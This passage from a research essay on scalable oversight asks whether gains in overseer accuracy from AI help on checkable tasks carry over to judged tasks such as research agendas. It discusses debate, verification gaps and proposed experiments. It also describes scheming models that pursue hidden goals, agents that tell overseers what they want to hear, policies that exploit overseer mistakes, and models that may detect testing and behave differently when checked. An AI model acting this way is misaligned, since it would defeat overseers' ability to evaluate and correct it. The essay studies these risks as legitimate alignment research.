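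Periodically refitting the checker on human-checked claims might correct this, as refitting on test results did for code. The factuality experiments described here kept their checkers fixed during training. Checking 100 biographies for a single refit would cost about $400 at the price Min and colleagues paid. At the $7.50 per claim Niwa and colleagues paid, it would cost nearly $19,000 if each biography contained 25 claims.

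## Whether results carry over to tasks that can only be judged

Suppose experimenters have measured how much AI help improves overseers' accuracy on factual claims, forecasts and research results, each at several sizes of capability gap. They now want to predict how much the same help would improve judgements about research agendas, where nobody can measure accuracy. Let $U_d(g)$ be the assistance uplift in domain $d$ at capability gap $g$. The prediction needs a model such as

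$$U_d(g) = f(g, v_d, h_d, t_d) + \varepsilon_d$$

Here $v_d$ is how verifiable the domain's tasks are, $h_d$ is how difficult they are, and $t_d$ is how much relevant training data the models have seen. The term $\varepsilon_d$ covers whatever is specific to the domain. The experimenters fit $f$ to the domains that have ground truth, then use it to calculate a value for a domain that has none.

This inference makes three assumptions:

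- a capability gap of a given size means the same thing in different domains;
- verifiability has a regular effect on the uplift when difficulty and training data are the same;
- policies and overseers behave the same way whether or not the truth will ever come out.

The assumption about gaps already has problems. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap between two models as the difference in the share of problems each solved, but nobody can calculate such a share for research agendas. Engels and colleagues avoided this by using a measure of general ability, but their curves still differed greatly between games.

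Having few domains also makes the prediction very uncertain. Suppose the uplift at some gap is 14 points for factual claims, 10 for forecasts and 6 for replications. If a fourth domain resembles these three as much as they resemble each other, the usual 95% prediction interval for its uplift runs from about −10 to 30 points. With ten domains and the same spread, the interval would be about 0 to 20. The prediction also depends on the choice of $f$. The average of the three figures is 10, but a straight line through them predicts 2 for the next step down. Whether such a line is justified depends on how regularly uplift changes with verifiability, which existing experiments can partly test.

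### Where checking is easier than producing

We would have a reason to expect weak overseers to cope with judged tasks if recognising good work were easier than producing it in every domain. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that these models were also better critics. Oversight could therefore get easier or harder as models grow, depending on which change is faster, and this may differ between tasks.

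*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap. A computational gap exists where finding a solution takes much more work than checking it. An aesthetic gap exists where people can recognise fine prose they could not write. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list, and researchers can trace it to particular training data.

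To study factual gaps, the researchers invented 150 facts (for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari) and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, so a gap opened early in training, and it usually closed with more exposure. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models produced the new answer but often still accepted the old one.

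Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, which they asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of professional basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little coverage of the answers, the models could neither produce nor verify them. With more coverage they could verify answers but not produce them, and with plenty they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

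Old and recent basketball scores are about equally verifiable, since people can look up either with similar ease. The gap still varied with the year of the game, probably because of training data. Researchers comparing facts with proofs could easily mistake such an effect for an effect of verifiability. Matching the facts and proofs for exposure in training would be difficult, because developers rarely publish their training data in full. Even in the controlled experiment, researchers could not tell from the usual measure of training progress when the gap opened or closed.

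Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared nine sets of problems that all have answer keys or exact rules. They tested 37 language models as solvers and checkers, and measured how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. If $s$ is the solver's accuracy, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, the gain is

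$$\frac{s q_1}{s q_1 + (1-s)(1-q_0)} - s$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers will be correct.

Gains were largest for sudoku, 3SAT (a logic problem) and two sets of school mathematics problems. They were smaller for general knowledge and science questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, although its answers are exact.

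An experimenter with the answer key can score a sudoku and a science question equally easily, but a model without the key can check the sudoku much more easily. Ranking tasks by how easily an experimenter can establish the truth therefore doesn't rank them by how hard they are to oversee. Any inference from these tasks to tasks that can only be judged depends on how difficult oversight is.

When solver and checker came from different model families, the gain was larger on tasks that were easier for the solvers, and smaller when the two models tended to write similar solutions. Lu and colleagues found that checkers more similar to the solver accepted more wrong answers. Two domains could therefore appear to differ in verifiability when they differ in difficulty or in how similar the models are.

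### From olympiad proofs to fiction

Written proofs are closer to judged tasks, because an answer key can't settle whether each step has enough support. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging 1,860 steps in solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or on a result that the model had not properly justified.

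Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker need not be as capable as the model it checks. But this is a weak test. A model that accepted every step would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right, so to do better it only has to reject more wrong steps than sound ones.

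Weaker models accepted almost every step. One specialised checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in an older set of solutions, most of them to problems with short answers. On the new set it scored 37.3, worse than the researchers' baseline for guessing. An experimenter who used the older score to predict the newer one would have been badly wrong, even though both sets were mathematics.

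*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a generation–verification gap even in fiction, which has no ground truth. A small Qwen model wrote several stories for each prompt and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 tended to prefer the chosen story to a single attempt. This preference grew with the number of stories and was stronger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

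The experiment measured quality by GPT-5.2's preference, so it shows that the two models' preferences agree. If both models overrated ornate prose, the gap would look the same. Human judgements give the finding some independent support. After the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on comparisons made by its original version, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories in 70.5% of pairs.

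AI judges were less consistent. When they scored stories against a list of criteria, GPT-5.2 gave the original model's stories an average of 45.4 and the trained model's 50.1, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave them 40.8 and 40.0. Yet Claude preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons, and no later fact can show whether the scores or the comparisons were the better measure.

Motwani and colleagues also trained models to give health advice, using criteria that are easier to check, such as whether an answer lists every side effect of a treatment. They varied whether the list of criteria was fixed or grew during training, and whether the judge scored each answer separately or compared answers in pairs.

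| List of criteria | Judging | Fiction: win rate against the original model | Health advice: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | Pairs | 69.6% | Not given |
| Growing | Separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing | Pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

With a growing list, comparing pairs helped a lot on fiction and a little on health advice. The researchers suggest that separate scores work well when criteria are easy to check. A developer who tested the method only on health advice might have dropped the pairwise comparisons to save computing power, and so lost most of the improvement on fiction.

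### Whether the benefit of debate carries over

A way of overseeing models can also work in one domain and fail in another. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of two-option questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. In three of the sets, the answer depended on an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. (The ninth set combined text and images.)

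The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Debaters have an article that the judge can't see | Judge and debaters see the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Much of the earlier evidence for debate came from a single reading task in which the text was hidden from judges. Predictions based on that evidence would mostly have been wrong about the results in the last column. Even on the hidden-text task, judges did best when they were given the article and answered without a debate.

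The effect of stronger debaters also varied. They improved the judge's accuracy when it had no access to the article, but made little difference when everyone saw the same text. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information the judges can't get themselves. So tasks can differ in how much stronger debaters help the judge, as well as in how accurate the judge is.

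The researchers also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they were much better at rejecting its wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. The more accurate arrangement therefore depends partly on how often the model chooses the right answer, which nobody knows for tasks that can only be judged.

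Elasky and colleagues' results on code and puzzles suggest that debate gives weak judges a better reward signal only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict which pairs of models would benefit. The stronger model was better at checking than at producing in every pair, including the two where debate failed. A model may have a large gap and still be no better than the judge at recognising good answers.

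Experimenters need ground truth to measure the critic's advantage over the judge. The judge's behaviour is easier to study, because researchers can read its responses and count how often it works through a claim for itself. Elasky and colleagues did this for correct verdicts. In the pairs where debate helped, judges checked the answer themselves in at least 91% of correct verdicts after a full debate. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only from the policy, but in 31% after a full debate.

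Researchers could also measure how often the judge checks when it assesses research agendas, because counting checks across all verdicts, right or wrong, needs no answer key. A similar fall in checking would be a warning that the judge had started to defer to the critic. Frequent checking would be weaker evidence of good oversight, because a judge can check carefully and still be mistaken.

In these experiments, the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, and later replies changed few verdicts. Later replies may matter more on tasks that can only be judged. A judge can test an objection to a program by working through an example, but it may need to hear the reply to tell whether an objection to a research agenda is fair. Elasky and colleagues describe the use of debate on less checkable tasks as a hypothesis they have not tested.

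### The objection that transfer cannot be validated

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more general objection. They distinguish a *true task*, which developers want an AI system to perform, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to score. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system could become very good at the proxy by learning how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, the skill may be of little use for designing better ones. To find out, developers would have to score the system's work on the true task, which they can't do reliably.

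They see two ways forward. One is a theory of how training generalises that is good enough to predict performance on the true task. The other is to improve people's ability to evaluate the true task, for example with debate or by breaking it into simpler questions. But using an oversight method to check that results carry over to the true task would be circular if the only reason to trust the method there is that results carry over. There would have to be a separate reason to trust it, such as a theoretical argument or evidence from very similar tasks.

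A further difficulty with breaking a task into parts is that the parts may share assumptions, as when many studies support the conclusion that a new model is safe to release. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Each of ten studies is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models work, which still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is wrong, the results provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 5% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%).

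An overseer could judge all ten studies correctly and still be wrong about the conclusion by a factor of 50. Scoring claims or forecasts separately would not reveal this weakness. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can predict sets of related events. This would measure how well the agents combine evidence, and their predictions could still be checked against a ground truth.

Scientists have often corrected poor judgements by testing them. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment may not allow such corrections, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

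They propose two kinds of stand-in for tasks that can't be scored. The first is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, which let experimenters measure how much an oversight method helps the non-experts, as in Cotra's sandwiching. These tasks can involve judgements too subtle for an answer key, but the method treats the experts as right. On the tasks that matter most, experts may share the flaw the experiment is meant to detect. The specialists in DeepFact missed many false claims, even in their own fields, before they saw evidence from AI checkers.

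The second consists of research completed after a model's training data ends. Experimenters could give an agent a project's notes, meeting records and code up to some date, have it continue the work, and compare its progress with what the human researchers did next. This tests decisions about what to try next, which are a large part of judging an agenda. However, the newer the model, the fewer such projects exist. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, but results for those models would have to carry over to stronger ones. The record also shows how the chosen direction turned out, but rarely what an abandoned one would have led to.

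### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful because he divides the work differently. He thinks developers should first automate the alignment research they can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as proof. They could then do a great deal of it and use the results to help automate the rest safely. He calls the rest "conceptual" research, which he defines by how people can evaluate it rather than by the kind of thinking it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could test its predictions.

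On this plan, evidence from checkable tasks could carry over to judged ones in stages. For example, experiments on checkable research might produce better ways of detecting deception, which could make AI systems' advice on conceptual questions more trustworthy.

Some of this empirical work is under way. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a language model. For deception, the agents' best method improved measured safety more than experienced researchers' ideas did, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is progress on a measurable goal, but someone still has to judge whether the measurements capture what matters about deception, and that is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

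The plan also depends on AI systems reporting what they find. When a model points out a missing assumption in an argument, people can often confirm that it is missing, but they have no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Training that rewards correct objections could therefore improve the objections a model raises without showing how many it leaves out.

Joshua Clymer makes a related proposal in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He suggests rewarding AI agents for investigating questions well, on topics where the graders have no strong opinions. Developers would keep research from after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents could discover its main results. Clymer expects good habits to carry over to harder questions only if the agents are broadly honest to begin with. An agent that has learned to make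 its reasoning look sensible to people might do as well as an honest one on questions people can grade, then tell them what they want to hear on the rest.

A reader of Clymer's post objected that an agent might be able to tell original work from work that people already know how to evaluate. This could undermine the assumption that policies behave the same way whether or not the truth will become known. Hiding the difference from the agent might require withholding so much knowledge that it could no longer do useful research.

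Overseers may also behave differently on tasks that can only be judged. Participants in experiments often earn money for correct answers, and some learn the right answer after each question. Someone who assesses research agendas for years may never learn which assessments were right, so they may have neither the incentive nor the chance to improve.

### Questions that resolve are a selected kind

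Questions with answers are not a random sample of the questions people need to judge. Someone had to be able to state each one precisely, and it had to have an outcome that others would accept. For example, Bosse and colleagues discarded most of their candidate forecasting questions, partly because many were ambiguous or hard to settle. Published replications are similarly limited to studies that someone was able and willing to repeat.

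Suppose that a share $r$ of the decisions in a research programme eventually resolve, and that an overseer is right on a share $a$ of those. Even if every decision has a right answer, the overseer's accuracy on all of them could be anywhere in the range

$$ra \le A_{\text{all}} \le ra + (1-r)$$

If a tenth of the decisions resolve and the overseer is right on 90% of those, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Scoring more of the resolved decisions would make the 90% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow this range. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how the unresolved decisions resemble the resolved ones.

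Partially verifiable tasks may not closely resemble tasks that can only be judged. In forecasting, it is often a good strategy to assume that the near future will look like the recent past, but this is much less useful for deciding whether a new line of research deserves ten years of work. A human or AI overseer could learn the strategy from resolved questions and apply it to tasks where it works poorly.

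Checking a random sample solves this problem only in a domain where someone could check any item. It doesn't work for research agendas, because nobody can pay to find out which of 100 randomly chosen agendas were best.

### Predicting a domain before its answers are revealed

Although nobody can test the inference on research agendas themselves, experimenters can test whether the same kind of inference works between domains that do have answers. They could proceed as follows:

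1. Choose several domains that differ in how hard they are for an overseer to check, and use the same policies, overseers and forms of help in all of them.
2. Measure the uplift at three or more capability gaps in every domain except one. In that one, record the overseers' verdicts but leave the correct answers with a separate team.
3. Ask forecasters who have seen only the other results to predict the hidden domain's curve, with a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing each value.
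4. Reveal the answers and compare the predictions with two simple guesses, which are no uplift at all and the average uplift in the other domains.
5. Repeat with a different domain hidden each time.

Hiding the domain that is hardest to check is the most informative test. Predicting results for replications from those for mathematics and factual claims resembles the step to judged tasks, because both require extrapolating beyond the measured range. Success at predicting factual claims from mathematics and replications would be less reassuring, since that only requires interpolation.

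In hindsight, the experiments by Kenton and colleagues serve as a rough test of whether results carry over. A forecaster who used only the tasks with a hidden article would have predicted too large a benefit for the other tasks. The rule that Elasky and colleagues propose for when debate helps is a better candidate for making predictions. Before a debate about factual claims, for example, researchers could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on a separate set of labelled claims, then predict whether debate will help. The rule is now based on only five pairs of models, so the evidence for it would be much stronger if it worked in several new domains.

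The main weakness of this test is the small number of domains. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the result only 60% of the time. In five independent domains, at least four of the five ranges would still contain the result about a third of the time. Using many topics within each domain would provide more data, but the results for two sets of medical claims are less independent than the results for medical claims and election forecasts. Each domain can also be used for a real test only once, because after its results are public, later forecasters and the models that help them may already have access to them.

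### Taking the checks away by degrees

Domains differ in difficulty and training data as well as verifiability, which confounds comparisons between them. Experimenters can avoid this by using a single checkable task and gradually restricting what the overseer may use. With computer programs, for example, the steps could be as follows.

| Step | What the overseer can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | The results of all the tests |
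| 2 | The results of a tenth of the tests |
| 3 | The program, which it may run but has no tests for |
| 4 | The text of the program only |
| 5 | Only the policy's description of the program |

The experimenters keep all the tests and score every verdict against them. Because the programs are the same at each step, neither their difficulty nor the policy's training data can explain a change in the overseer's accuracy. At each step, some overseers should work alone and others with AI help, and the policies should vary in strength.

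In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to grade answers to hard mathematics problems and compared the grades with those of an exact checking program. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it didn't. Qwen3-1.7B, a model several hundred times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Having a reference answer can therefore matter far more than a very large difference in ability.

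The steps in between would show how that advantage disappears. If the uplift from AI help declined steadily from step 1 to step 5, that would support a regular effect. If it collapsed between steps 3 and 4, when the overseer can no longer run the program, good results from the first three steps would be a poor guide to tasks with nothing to run. The uplift might also grow as the checks disappear, because the overseer has fewer ways to find errors alone.

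Experimenters could also vary the share of programs checked by tests during training, where policies learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes. They could train several policies, each with a different share of its programs (all, half, a tenth or none) rewarded according to test results and the rest according to a judge. They could then compare how many of each policy's programs actually work.

However, a program either works or doesn't, even if nobody runs it. This procedure therefore hides a fact from the overseer but can't imitate a task where the right answer depends on taste. It is closer to judging the research agenda whose merits depend on what people would otherwise have discovered, because that question may have a factual answer that nobody can find.

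The same set-up could partly test whether policies and overseers behave differently when they expect their work to be checked. Experimenters would tell some of them that tests will eventually score their work and tell others that nobody will check it, then secretly score both groups with the same tests. A higher error rate in the second group would be evidence against the assumption. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence for it, at least with AI systems. Davidson and colleagues saw signs that recent models can recognise when they are being tested, and a capable model has good reason to suspect that someone can run its program.
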